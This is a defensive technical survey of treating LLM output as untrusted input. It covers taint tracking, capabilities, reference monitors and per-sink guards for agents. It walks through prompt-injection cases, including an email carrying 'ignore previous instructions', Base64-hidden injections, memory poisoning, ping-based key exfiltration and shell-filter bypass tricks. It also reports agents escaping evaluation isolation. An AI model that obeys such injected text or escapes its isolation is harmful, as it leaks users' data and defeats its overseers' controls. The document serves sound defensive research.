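# Treating language-model output as untrusted input: taint tracking, capabilities and information-flow control in software built on LLMs

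## Why a model's output cannot be trusted, and the security ideas used to contain it

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes a piece of text and produces a likely continuation. By itself it can only produce text, but developers increasingly connect LLMs to other software, where that text can become a database query, a shell command, part of a web page or an email sent in somebody's name. The model's output depends on everything in its input, and much of that input comes from web pages, shared documents and incoming mail written by strangers. Anyone who can write in those places has some influence over the model's output, and therefore over what the connected software does.

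A prompt injection is text in the data a model reads that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. One defence is to train models to ignore such text. Another is to treat the model's output as untrusted input, as a careful web developer treats whatever a visitor types into a form. Ordinary code must then check the output before anything acts on it. That code needs to know where a piece of data came from, who may read it and which actions it may influence. Research on shared computers in the 1960s and 1970s produced the main techniques for this, including taint tracking, capabilities and information-flow control, which designers of LLM software are now adapting.

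### The agent loop

An agent is a program that repeatedly asks a model what to do next and carries out the tool calls it proposes. A tool is simply a function the program can run, such as a mailbox search. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, described the bare mechanism. The developer tells the model to write a line in a set form, such as `action:search_email(...)`, whenever it needs to search email. Ordinary code scans the output for that pattern, pulls out the search terms and runs the search. Current models write their tool calls in a structured format, typically JSON, but the principle has not changed. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a loop that runs like this:

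1. The program starts a conversation history with a system message, which holds the developer's standing instructions, and a user message, which holds the task.
2. It joins the whole history into a single string and passes it to the model, along with descriptions of the available tools.
3. The model returns either a final answer or a proposed tool call, meaning the name of a tool and its arguments.
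4. The program runs the tool. Nothing forces it to: the model has only produced text, and the decision to execute belongs to the application.
5. The program appends the tool's result to the history and goes back to step 2, until a final answer comes.

Costa and colleagues write a tool as a function f : D × str\* → D × str, where D is the datastore, the part of the world that tools can read and change. A tool call therefore returns an updated datastore and some text. The text is added to the history, and the next proposed call depends on the whole history. If an attacker has written anything into D, a tool that reads it adds the attacker's words to the history at step 5, and the next pass through step 3 depends on them.

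Costa and colleagues give a simple example. An employee asks an assistant to summarise recent emails about progress on Project X and send the summary to the employee's manager. Suppose the assistant has tools to search the mailbox, read messages and send mail. One of the emails it retrieves is from an attacker and contains instructions to "ignore previous instructions" and forward the top email in the mailbox to the attacker's address. The history now holds the system message, the request and, say, a dozen emails, and the model must produce the next tool call. That call may send the summary to the manager, as requested, or it may send the wrong email to the attacker. Both calls are well formed and use a tool that the task needs, so a program that merely executes the model's calls has no basis for choosing between them. Removing the send tool would prevent the theft, but it would also prevent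 the assistant from completing the task. A less noticeable attack could keep the manager as the recipient and change what the summary says.

Untrusted input can reach a model through many channels besides email. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, treat as untrusted all retrieved documents, web pages, tool results and file contents, as well as the output of other agents and anything the agent has saved in long-term memory. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, add the names and descriptions of third-party tools, which the model also reads, and data that contains no instruction, such as a false value for a payment field. Hostile text can also be disguised. In experiments for *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), an early study of these attacks, researchers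 hid the first part of an injection in the middle of a full Wikipedia article and tied the second part to a particular search query. An injection also succeeded when they encoded an instruction in Base64, which turns text into an unreadable run of letters and digits that a filter for suspicious phrases would not match.

### Why SQL could be repaired and a prompt cannot

SQL injection in web applications involves a similar confusion of data with commands. Suppose a site looks up a customer with the query `SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = '...'` and pastes whatever the visitor typed between the quotation marks. If a visitor types `x' OR '1'='1`, the first quotation mark in the input closes the string and the rest becomes part of the condition. The condition is now true for every row, so the database returns every customer.

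The repair works because SQL has a grammar, which a parser enforces by turning each statement into a tree whose pieces have fixed roles, such as table, condition or value. With a parameterised query, the developer sends the statement with a blank for the value, which is filled only after the tree's structure is settled, so no typed text can become a condition. Narisetty and colleagues place SQL injection in a series with the buffer overflows of the 1990s, which processors contained by not executing memory that holds data, and with cross-site scripting, where attackers insert scripts into web pages. They conclude that structural defences succeeded against these attacks where detection had failed.

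A prompt has no separate place for data, and no rule of English marks which words are data and which are instructions. "Send the figures to Anna by Friday" is an instruction when the employee types it, and a fact to report when it appears in a colleague's email. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's tool that scores CVs, where a candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview. David C argues that the model has no internal categories for data and instructions and only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word).

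The message roles in the agent loop are marks inside the same string as the data, and the model has only learned to give them weight, so they do not enforce a separation between instructions and data as a parser does. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) accordingly rates delimiters and role labels as useful engineering but not a hard security boundary. *ASIDE* (2025) changes the model itself. Before processing begins, it rotates the embedding of every data token (the list of numbers that represents the token), so that the same word has one representation as an instruction and another as data. An attacker's wording cannot forge this signal, but the model's response to it still depends on training, whereas a database's parser enforces the separation without any training.

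*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) gives a three-part proof that a model cannot perfectly prevent attacks from untrusted text if its architecture doesn't enforce a separation between instructions and data. First, when instructions and data share one representation, the model cannot reliably tell them apart. Second, untrusted text reaches the computation that controls behaviour, because attention (the mechanism by which each token influences the others) runs over all of the text. Third, a finite amount of training cannot guarantee the right behaviour for the infinitely many ways of phrasing one attack. Current models might still resist most attacks, and the proof might not apply to future architectures.

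A defence that works on most inputs offers little protection when the attacker chooses the input. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) argues that if a separation is only probabilistic, an attacker can run an optimiser until it finds an input that fails. Published defences have been broken in roughly this way. Narisetty and colleagues report that Nasr and colleagues tested twelve, most with reported attack success near zero, and broke most of them more than 90% of the time by designing attacks against each defence. They also cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, since superseded, in coding environments: attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Narisetty and colleagues read this as a climb towards certainty, but a hundred independent attempts at 4.7% each would succeed at least once about 99% of the time, so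 some of the test cases evidently resisted repeated attempts. Even so, an assistant that reads mail all day gives an attacker many attempts.

Even perfect separation of instructions from data would leave a problem, because people often want an agent to follow instructions it finds in data. Willison gives the example of asking an agent to update a to-do list with the action items in an email from Julia. Similarly, a coding agent that ignored the setup instructions in a project's documentation would be of little use. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) therefore calls for both a way to tell instructions from data and a deterministic mechanism for deciding when it is safe to follow a newly found instruction. The paper conjectures that persistent attackers will always get around separation inside the model, and it looks for the mechanism outside the model. David C, writing as a practitioner,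 likewise advises designers to assume the model will sometimes obey the attacker and to limit the consequences with ordinary non-LLM code.

### Following data from source to sink

Limiting the damage starts with knowing where data came from. A source is a place where data enters the system, such as an inbox or a web page, and a sink is a place where data takes effect, such as a database query or a tool call. On a shopping site, the box for customer reviews is a source and the page that displays them is a sink. A label on a value records who may have influenced it (its integrity) and who may read it (its confidentiality). Taint tracking passes the labels of inputs on to everything computed from them. If the site's code trims a review, translates it and joins it to a heading, the result is still labelled as text from a stranger, so the code that builds the page can treat it as untrusted.

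Denning, in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, supplied the mathematics in 1976. Access controls of the time settled who could open a file, and mostly ignored where the contents went afterwards. In Denning's model every object has a security class, which is its label. A → B means that information of class A may flow into class B, and A ⊕ B is the class of anything computed from both. A program may store f(a₁, ..., aₙ) in b only if

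class(a₁) ⊕ ... ⊕ class(aₙ) → class(b).

The classes form a lattice, so any two of them have a least class above both. Combined data therefore always has a label, and that label is no stricter than it needs to be. Denning gives the example of a system with medical, financial and criminal records, where a report that combines medical and financial data may go only into a file whose class includes both. The same rule applies to integrity. In the Project X request, a summary of eleven emails from colleagues and one from a stranger gets the same integrity label as the stranger's email. The label means only that an outsider may have shaped the summary, which may still be correct.

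Copying is the easy case. A program that writes a password into a log file causes an explicit flow: the data itself moves. An implicit flow is information revealed by which branch a program takes. A login page that answers "unknown user" to some names and "wrong password" to others tells a visitor which accounts exist, though it never copies the list of accounts anywhere. Denning and Denning (1977), in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, reduced the effect to a single line, in which x is either 0 or 1:

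`y := 1; if x = 0 then y := 0`

At the end y equals x, although no statement copies x into y. When x is 1, the assignment inside the branch does not run, yet y still reveals x. A tracker that tracks only assignments will miss this. Denning describes an early remedy, Fenton's Data Mark Machine, an abstract computer that labels its memory and also keeps a label on the program counter, the register that holds the machine's place in the program. When the machine enters a branch, it adds the condition's label to the counter's label, so anything the branch writes must satisfy the condition's label too. It restores the old label when it leaves the branch. The problem is pressing for agents because the choice of the next tool call is itself a branch, and the basic loop makes that choice after the model has read the data.

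The property that rules out both kinds of flow is now called noninterference. It means that what an observer sees does not depend on data the observer may not learn. For example, if a payroll program publishes the number of staff, running it twice with different salaries and everything else the same must produce identical public pages. Denning and Denning had this aim in 1977, when they wanted a compiler to prove that nonconfidential results could not depend on confidential inputs. They also found that no checker can decide exactly which programs will ever leak, since it could then decide whether any program halts. Their checker therefore rejects every program whose text specifies a forbidden flow, including some in which the offending line could never run. The same problem of rejecting safe programs along with dangerous ones recurs when designers apply these ideas to agents.

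This research was first concerned with secrecy, but prompt injection is primarily an attack on integrity. MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977) sets out Biba's model, which concerns improper modification. The model separates direct threats, such as one program overwriting another's files, from indirect ones, in which a program takes in data or code that somebody malicious prepared. The report compares the direct kind to a knife attack and the indirect kind to poisoned food. A hostile email is an indirect threat. Stopping such threats requires knowing, at each access, where the information first came from and the path it took, which labels can record.

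Narisetty and colleagues restate Biba's protection as two rules. A program that reads low-integrity data drops to that level, and a program at a low level may not modify anything at a higher one. Office software does something similar when it opens a downloaded document with macros disabled. David C relays a version for language models from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which, while a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. In the Project X request, this rule stops both the theft and the summary, because a stranger has no right to send mail from the employee's account. Much of the design work on secure agents aims to allow the summary while still blocking the theft.

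### Limiting what a program may do

In the email example, the attacker cannot read the mailbox but gets the assistant, which can, to do it. Security researchers call a program in this position a confused deputy. Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy (or why capabilities might have been invented)* introduced the term with a story about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write in the system directory where it kept usage statistics, and that directory also held the billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the output overwrote the billing information. This happened even though no line of the compiler's code was wrong, because the compiler had authority from both the user and the system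 and no way to specify which it was using for a given request.

Hardy's solution was the capability, an unforgeable token that both names a resource and gives the right to use it. The idea goes back to mid-1960s work at MIT on computers that run many people's programs at once. With capabilities, the user gives the compiler a token for a file the user may already write to, instead of a file name. A user with no token for the billing file cannot pass one to the compiler. Unix file descriptors, the numbers by which a running program refers to its open files, are similar. The lecture slides *The Confused Deputy* explain that a program cannot gain access to a new file by guessing a number; it must inherit the descriptor or receive it from another program. For the assistant, the equivalent would be a token for sending mail to the manager, in place of a general tool that accepts any address. David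 C doubts that capabilities solve the problem fully for LLMs, and calls the LLM an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers could rewrite the compiler to specify whose authority it was using, but no one can rewrite a model so that it reliably identifies whose request it is carrying out. A narrow token still helps because it limits what a confused model can do.

Something has to check each use of authority. The classical design for this is the reference monitor, a component that allows or refuses every access according to a policy. An operating system's kernel acts as one when it checks permissions each time a program opens a file. Irvine, a computer scientist at the US Naval Postgraduate School, traces the concept to *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force by Anderson (1972). MITRE lists three requirements: the monitor sees every access, nobody can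 tamper with it, and one can prove that it enforces its policy. In an agent, the monitor fits naturally at step 4 of the loop, between the proposed tool call and its execution. The need for proof is a reason to build it from a small amount of ordinary code rather than from a second model, which an attacker could also compromise through prompt injection.

The policy should follow least privilege, which gives each program only the permissions its task needs. Narisetty and colleagues count it among the Saltzer–Schroeder principles of 1975. Android applies it by keeping one app out of another app's files. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes the harm a small lapse could cause in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Claude Code asked for human approval before running many shell commands that could send data out, but by mistake it let `ping` run without approval. An instruction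 hidden in a code file led the agent to read secret keys and then ping an address that contained them, and looking up that address sent the keys to the attacker's server. The paper also explains that least privilege is harder to apply to agents than to phone apps. A developer can list an app's permissions in advance because the app does a fixed set of things, whereas an agent receives its task as a sentence, and the task may change halfway through.

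### Whom the threat model trusts

Any claim that a design is secure rests on a threat model, which states what the attacker controls and what the defender assumes. In this field, defenders usually trust the user, the system prompt and the tool code, but not retrieved content. Costa and colleagues trust user messages, system messages, tool descriptions and the model itself. Their attacker can tamper with data that tools fetch from untrusted sources and observe the effects of some tool calls. Narisetty and colleagues add that the attacker knows the whole design, including its defences, and adapts to it, but does not control the model's weights or the code that enforces the policy.

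Each of these assumptions can fail. Willison pointed out early that users paste text they did not write, so a system that trusts the user also trusts whoever wrote the pasted text. Kim and colleagues count poisoned tool descriptions among the ordinary attacks by outsiders, while Costa and colleagues assume the descriptions are sound, so a design like theirs needs someone to vet third-party tools. Memory can also be compromised. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recounts an attack on ChatGPT's macOS app in which a hostile web page or document planted instructions in the app's store of memories about the user, and the app treated them like the user's own preferences. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to the attacker's server, hidden in the address of an invisible image.

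*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues for a stricter threat model, in which the model itself is untrusted and nothing is assumed about its behaviour. A prohibited action must fail whether the model is following an injected instruction, has made an error, carries a backdoor from training or is pursuing aims of its own. The trusted parts are the operating system, the sandbox, the policy, the reference monitor and any machinery for labels. They must withstand attacks by the model, just as a kernel must withstand a hostile program. The paper cites an incident in which OpenAI's agents, running in internal evaluations with reduced safeguards, got past their isolation through shared infrastructure and compromised systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

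The choice between the two threat models affects which defences suffice. Suppose the assistant in the Project X request fixes its plan before it opens any email: search, summarise, send to the manager. Under the usual threat model, the plan is trustworthy because nothing hostile had reached the language model when it wrote the plan. Under the stricter one, the plan is untrusted output, and ordinary code must still check that the recipient really is the manager. Costa and colleagues concede part of the point, noting that language models misread requests and make needless tool calls even when none of the data is malicious. The stricter threat model also has a gap, because a monitor can perfectly enforce a policy that fails to express what the user meant. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists verifying that a policy matches the user's intent as an open research problem.

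## Finding and guarding the places where output is executed

Under any threat model, the designer starts by listing every sink that the language model's output can reach, then puts the strongest available guard in front of each one. Most of these guards are older than language models because most of the sinks are too. In *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) examined eight classic web attacks, including SQL injection, in applications where a model stands between the attacker and the sink. They conclude that the model usually passes the attacker's influence on to a component that was already unsafe with untrusted input, rather than creating the weakness itself.

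OWASP, a nonprofit foundation for software security, includes the problem in its widely used list of security risks as *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*. The entry covers output that an application passes to other components without enough checking. OWASP compares this to giving users indirect access to extra functions. Its first recommendation is to treat the model like any other user and validate its output.

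### Drawing up the list

One way to find the sinks, the places where output is executed, is to start at each call to the model and follow the returned text forward until the program discards it or something acts on it. This includes text that the program saves, since a chat history or a stored report may reach a sink weeks later. A second pass works backwards from dangerous functions, such as those that run shell commands, evaluate code, render templates or fetch web addresses. Which guards are possible at each sink depends largely on whether the model writes the whole command or only a value inside it, and on whose permissions the command runs with.

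Published vulnerabilities suggest where to look first. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,888 vulnerabilities in open-source AI components listed as targets on a bug-bounty platform. Five researchers worked out how each attack proceeded, and only 41 of the flaws needed a model somewhere in the chain. A flaw that runs code when somebody loads a malicious model file, for example, needs no model output. Of the 41, 20 involved generated code or expressions, 7 generated database queries, 7 the model's choice of tools or arguments, 4 the display of output and 3 its parsing. Just over half of the 41 had the highest severity rating. The proportions must partly reflect where bounty hunters look, but generated code is a sensible place to start.

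Some sinks are easy to miss because they look like data. Langroid, a framework for building agents, included an agent that asked the model for a query plan and passed a calculation from one of the plan's fields to `pandas.eval()`, a function that evaluates expressions. An attacker who got the right expression into that field could run commands on the host (CVE-2025-46725). A plan with exactly the right fields could still contain the attack. The code that parses a model's output can also be vulnerable, and Ma and colleagues cite a 2025 flaw in the tool-call parser of vLLM, a program for running models. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) also lists code patches, package manifests and the workflow files that tell a build server what to run. Even a comment field is a sink if a bot or another agent acts on the comments.

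### Searching the code automatically

Static taint analysis can do part of this search by reading a program without running it and reporting paths from a source to a sink. In an application built on an LLM, the path runs through the model, which may summarise, translate or act on the text. As Cai, Wen and Tang explain in *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), a tracker that follows exact strings or memory locations cannot connect the model's output to its input. A cautious analysis therefore treats everything the model returns as tainted.

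LLMSmith, an early tool of this kind, looked for chains of calls between an application's public functions and dangerous ones, then tried to exploit them with prompts. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian report that it found 20 vulnerabilities in 11 frameworks. *A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy* (2023) lists 13 vulnerabilities in six frameworks, figures that seem to come from an earlier stage of the same work. Of those, 12 of the vulnerabilities allowed remote code execution, meaning that an outsider could run code of their choice on the server. The researchers also tested 51 applications and found that 17 were vulnerable.

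The most informative test of such tools comes from Liu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Make Agent Defeat Agent* (2025). Their own tool, AgentFuzz, combines static analysis with fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated inputs to see what breaks. It works in four steps:

1. A static pass finds the sinks in an agent's code and the chains of calls that lead to them.
2. A model reads the names of the classes and methods along a chain and writes an ordinary request that ought to lead the agent there, such as a request to search some documents.
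3. AgentFuzz runs the agent on the request and scores it by how close the run came to the sink and how well the request's meaning fits the component. It rewrites the promising requests and tries again.
4. When a request reaches the sink, AgentFuzz inserts a harmless test string and checks whether it arrives there as code.

Across 20 popular open-source agents, AgentFuzz identified 828 calls to dangerous functions, known as sinks, and reported 34 vulnerabilities in 14 agents. The researchers confirmed by hand that they could exploit all 34. LLMSmith, a static tool, found 10 of them on the same agents and raised 332 false alarms, often about sinks whose inputs no user could control. It missed 16 flaws because its list of sinks had only three functions, and nine because agents pick their tools by name at runtime, which leaves no direct call in the code for a static tool to follow.

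AgentFuzz also misses some flaws. Liu and colleagues report that it found 97% of the known flaws, but they counted as known only the flaws that one of the two tools had found. They also checked a random sample of 83 call sites that AgentFuzz had passed as safe. Users had no control over the input in 78 of them, developers had added strict checks in four, and one was vulnerable. At that rate, the call sites they didn't check would contain roughly ten more flaws, though a single case is weak evidence. In the missed flaw, the agent stored the attacker's text and executed it in a later exchange, which is the main reason to keep saved text on the list. Flaws that span several tools are also hard to find, and *ChainFuzzer* (2026) applies fuzzing to them.

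Liu and colleagues found that agent developers often write their guards into the prompt even where a check in code would be easy. Microsoft's TaskWeaver agent, for example, had an instruction that its planner must reject requests containing security risks. The researchers needed prompt injection to get past the model's instructions or its own caution for 14 of the 34 vulnerabilities, and simple tricks were enough. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) studies putting security guidance in the tool descriptions that the model reads, and presents this as a complement to other defences. That role seems right, since the guidance still depends on the model's behaviour to have any effect.

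Developers can't yet rely on AI to repair the flaws they find. Ma and colleagues tested 20 combinations of repair agent and model, using models such as GPT-5.2-Codex that newer ones have since overtaken. Success rates were 10.8% lower on average for flaws where the attack passes through a language model than for conventional flaws. In tests, most of the failed patches either blocked the attack but broke the feature, or preserved the feature but didn't block the attack.

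### Choosing a guard for each sink

The strongest guards prevent the sink from treating the output as a command. Where that is impossible, a program can check the output against a list of permitted values. If neither is possible, it can run the command in an environment where it can do little damage. The table applies this order to the common sinks.

| Sink | Strongest usual guard | What can still go wrong |
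|---|---|---|
| Database query, model supplies a value | Fixed query with bound parameters | A valid but wrong value |
| Database query, model writes all of it | Restricted grammar, read-only role, row-level permissions | Any query within those limits |
| Shell command | Fixed program with an argument list; otherwise a disposable sandbox | Harmful options of a permitted program |
| `eval` and similar functions | An evaluator limited to the task, such as arithmetic; otherwise a sandbox | Theft of anything inside the sandbox |
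| Server-side template | Fixed template, with the output as a variable | Misleading text |
| HTML or Markdown page | Encoding for the exact context, with limits on what the page may load | Misleading text and links |
| Web address | Address built by ordinary code; otherwise a list of permitted hosts | Data sent to a permitted host |
| File path | Choice from known files; otherwise a check that the full path lies inside a permitted folder | The wrong file in the right folder |
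| Deserialiser | A data-only format such as JSON | False data in the correct format |
| Tool arguments | Schema with narrow types, and a permission check | A valid call that nobody wanted |

The first kind of guard works well for templates. A template engine fills in a page by evaluating expressions that a developer has marked in the template. One widely used agent passed the model's response to the engine as the template itself, so an attacker who could get expressions into the response could run commands on the server. Keeping the template fixed and passing the response in as a variable prevents this, because the engine prints the variable's value without evaluating it. Parameterised queries use the same idea.

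A program can run a command by handing the shell one long string, which the shell splits into words and interprets, or by giving the operating system a program name and a list of separate arguments. The shell can treat a semicolon in the string as the start of a new command, but a semicolon in a separate argument is passed along as ordinary text. This difference mattered in CVE-2025-5277, which Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe from a report by the security firm Snyk. The flaw was in a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. The server offered a tool for running Amazon's cloud commands, and anyone who appended a second command to the input could run that one too. Such servers often run on a developer's own machine, where outsiders can't reach them but a coding assistant can. An instruction hidden in a project file could lead the model to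 append the extra command when the developer asked only for a list of storage folders.

Passing the arguments as a list would have stopped the second command, but not a harmful cloud command. Many programs also treat any argument that begins with a dash as an option, and some options overwrite files or start other programs. The tool should therefore hard-code the program name, permit only listed subcommands and mark where the options end.

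Encoding replaces characters with special meanings with harmless equivalents, and the right equivalent depends on where the text goes. In the body of a web page, replacing `<` with `&lt;` stops the browser from treating the text as a tag. Inside a script or a web address, the same replacement may do nothing. In a demonstration against DeepSeek's chat page, the attacker asked the model to decode a script written in Base64. The page then displayed the answer as live HTML, and the script could read the user's login token. Encoding belongs at the point of display because it works there regardless of how the text was produced.

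Web addresses are a sink even when nobody clicks on them, because a browser fetches an image as soon as a page shows it. The attack on ChatGPT's macOS app relied on this. OWASP recommends a content security policy, a set of rules that the site sends to the browser and that can restrict images to named hosts.

A server that fetches addresses for a model poses a different risk, because it can usually reach internal systems that outsiders can't. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built a concert-ticket assistant whose single tool fetched any address the model supplied. The assistant ran on the same machine as an administrative interface that accepted only local connections, so the tool could reach it. They tried five attacks on seven models and found that success varied widely between models. They attribute the vulnerability to the application's design and say the model mainly affects how likely an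 attack is to succeed. A safer tool would accept an event number and build the address itself. If the tool must accept arbitrary addresses, the code has to check which IP address each hostname resolves to, and check again after every redirect.

A file path such as `reports/../../secrets` starts in a permitted folder and ends outside it, so the program must work out the full path before checking it. A deserialiser turns stored text or bytes back into program objects, and some formats, such as Python's pickle, can run code while loading. No model output should reach a deserialiser for one of these formats. External entities can make an XML parser read local files, so support for them should be switched off.

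Schema validation is worth having at almost every sink, but how much it protects depends heavily on the schema. A field that accepts only five department names limits an attacker to those five values, while a field of type "string" may not restrict the attacker at all, as in Langroid. When the model writes a whole program, type checking can provide a much richer version of this check before the program runs.

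Some products are designed to run generated code, such as assistants that analyse spreadsheets by writing programs. Their main protection is a sandbox, ideally one with no network access, no credentials, fixed limits on time and memory, and nothing valuable inside. Liu and colleagues note that an attacker inside a container can still steal any keys the agent keeps there. They also found developers who had isolated the code runner but left a dangerous output parser outside the sandbox. A low-privilege account limits the harm in both cases.

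### A worked example: asking a database questions in English

In *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2023) built a small job site with a chatbot. Their example shows when binding parameters helps. The site's database has one table of users and one of job postings. Suppose Alice, who has an account, asks the chatbot for the five best-paid jobs in London.

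In the safer design, a developer has written the query in advance:

```sql
SELECT title, salary FROM job_postings
WHERE location = $1 ORDER BY salary DESC LIMIT 5
```

The model only has to return the word `London`, which the program binds to `$1`, so an attacker can at worst cause a search for the wrong city.

But the site's owner may want Alice to be able to ask anything, and nobody can write every query in advance. The chatbot that Pedro and colleagues tested let the model write the SQL. It used LangChain, a popular library for connecting models to other software, which sent the model the question and the database's structure, ran the query that came back, and then gave the model the rows to turn into an answer. Binding doesn't help in this design, because it protects a query's structure from its values, and here the model writes the structure. `SELECT email FROM users` is a valid query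 that Alice should not be able to run. OWASP advises developers to use parameterised queries for all database operations that involve model output, but this helps only when the developers write the queries themselves.

The 2023 experiments used models that are now outdated, mainly GPT-3.5, but they cover the options well. Pedro and colleagues selected seven attacks and ran each 30 times. Every attack worked every time on at least one of the two kinds of chatbot they built, and the lowest success rate was 60%. With LangChain's default prompt, the chatbot deleted a table when asked. Adding a rule against changing data stopped direct requests, but not a message that imitated an earlier, successful exchange. A rule against showing other people's data failed when the user claimed to be someone else. In the most elaborate attack, a job posting contained hidden instructions. When an innocent user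 asked about job descriptions, the chatbot changed another user's email address and then answered the question normally.

The prompt can't be the guard, so the limits have to sit in ordinary code or in the database. The tightest option is a restricted grammar, in which the model fills in a form and never writes SQL:

```json
{"table": "job_postings", "columns": ["title", "salary"],
 "where": {"column": "location", "equals": "London"},
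 "sort_by": "salary", "limit": 5}
```

Ordinary code checks the table and column names against a list, binds the value and assembles the query. The list is necessary because databases do not accept table or column names as bound parameters. This design is less flexible, since nobody can ask for an average salary until a developer adds averages to the form. A looser version lets the model write SQL, then parses it and accepts only a single `SELECT` over listed tables and functions.

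A read-only role is much easier to set up. The site opens a separate database connection for the chatbot, under an account that can read but not write. In the tests this stopped all four of the attacks that changed data through a query, including the one hidden in a job posting. It did nothing to stop Alice reading other users' details. For that, Pedro and colleagues wrote a program that rewrites each query so that it can only reach the user's own rows. If user 5 asks for every email address, the database receives this:

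```sql
SELECT email FROM (
  SELECT * FROM users WHERE user_id = 5
) AS users_alias
```

The rewriting took about two milliseconds and stopped both attacks that read other people's data. PostgreSQL, the database the researchers used, can restrict access to columns and rows, although they describe database permissions as too coarse because they apply to whole tables. A built-in row-level policy is probably safer than a home-made rewriter. However, many sites identify the user to the policy by setting a variable on the connection, and a query written by a model may be able to change that variable. A separate database account for each user avoids this problem, as does a grammar that forbids the functions that change the variable.

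One of the seven attacks got past all of these limits. An attacker wrote in a job posting that the real answer was that there were no jobs, and the chatbot repeated this to other users. The query and the permissions were both correct. Only a second model that inspected the query results caught this attack. The inspection added about 0.4 seconds per question, and Pedro and colleagues warn that an attacker could inject instructions into the second model too.

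### Why lists of forbidden strings fail

As a shortcut, many developers let the model write whole shell commands and block those that match a list of dangerous patterns. The security company Adversa AI surveyed this practice in June 2026 in *GuardFall*, which covers 11 popular open-source agents that write code or operate a computer. In 10 of them, the company found a way for a harmful command to get from the model to the shell.

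Filters that check the text of a command fail mainly because the shell rewrites the command before running it. The shell removes quotation marks, replaces variables with their values, and runs any inner commands and inserts their output into the line, so the filter checks something different from what will run. Adversa AI tested four kinds of disguise that take advantage of this: stray quotation marks inside a command's name, a variable that turns into a space, a name that an inner command produces, and an encoded script that the command line decodes and passes to another shell. Security researchers have known these tricks for decades. The fifth kind of case involves no disguise. Many everyday programs can delete or overwrite files if given the right options, and no list includes them all. Adversa AI found that a filter with thirty patterns did no better than one with three.

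For each agent, the testers extracted the filter from the source code and ran 13 to 23 cases through it. They then attacked the complete product, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its model, and checked whether a marker file had survived. The 11 agents fell into five groups.

| Design | Agents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns matched against the raw text | Hermes, opencode, Goose | opencode let through 16 of 16 cases, Goose 22 of 23; all five kinds worked on Hermes |
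| Command split into words before matching | Cline (optional filter), Roo Code | Cline let through 2 of 13, Roo Code 4 of 18 |
| No filter; the user approves commands | Aider, Plandex, Open Interpreter | No protection once automatic running is on |
| Container | OpenHands, SWE-agent | Host safe until someone chooses local mode |
| Command analysed much as a shell would | Continue | None of 21 cases ran without permission |

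Cline's filter let through 8 of the 13 cases when it had only a list of forbidden commands, and 2 when it also had a list of permitted ones.

Continue's filter splits the command into words as a shell would and checks any inner commands separately. It prompts the user whenever the line contains a variable or sends text to an interpreter, and it blocks a short list of destructive commands. The prompts are frequent because harmless commands also use variables. Users who tire of them can turn on an automatic mode in the command-line version, but 18 of 24 test attacks ran or would have run in that mode.

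Adversa AI calls this design the only sound one for an agent working directly on a developer's machine. "Sound" seems too strong, since the company's own report lists two gaps: commands inside quoted arguments, and the many less common programs with destructive options. Analysing a command also can't reveal harm in a file the command will read. In one of Adversa AI's demonstrations, an attacker changed a project's build file so that running the tests would first delete the developer's cloud credentials, and the agent, Plandex, then ran the ordinary test command. Only containment helps against this kind of attack, and a container looks like the better first choice where the workspace is disposable. For other cases, Adversa AI suggests running the agent with a temporary home folder that contains no keys.

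The attacks in the survey work only if the model produces the command and either automatic running or local mode is on, so the survey doesn't show that any hostile web page can take over these agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reliably refused when asked bluntly to produce the command, but complied when the same command appeared as a routine step in a build file or in a tool's documentation. Automatic running and local mode are both common on build servers, where nobody is present to approve commands. In Aider, a configuration file inside a hostile project could switch on automatic running of a test command.

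### Valid calls that are still wrong

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a shop's chatbot that would look up any order whose number a customer typed. The model extracted the number and passed it to a function that fetched the matching record. Neither a schema nor a read-only database role would have stopped this, because the number had the right format and the query only read data. But no code checked that the order belonged to the person asking. Order numbers were predictable, and the chatbot gave out other customers' email and delivery addresses.

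That flaw has a conventional repair, because the shop has a record of who owns each order. Other cases have no such record to check. In the Project X example, the employee may send mail to anyone, so a list of permitted recipients would not prevent the theft. Santos-Grueiro describes an agent that reads the log of a failed software build. The agent may use the log to identify which file to repair, but must not accept it as evidence that someone has approved the change. Both values can be well-formed text in a well-formed call, so a schema that checks names and types will accept both. To distinguish them, the program needs labels on the data that show where each value came from and what that source may be used to decide.

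## Labelling data and checking each tool call

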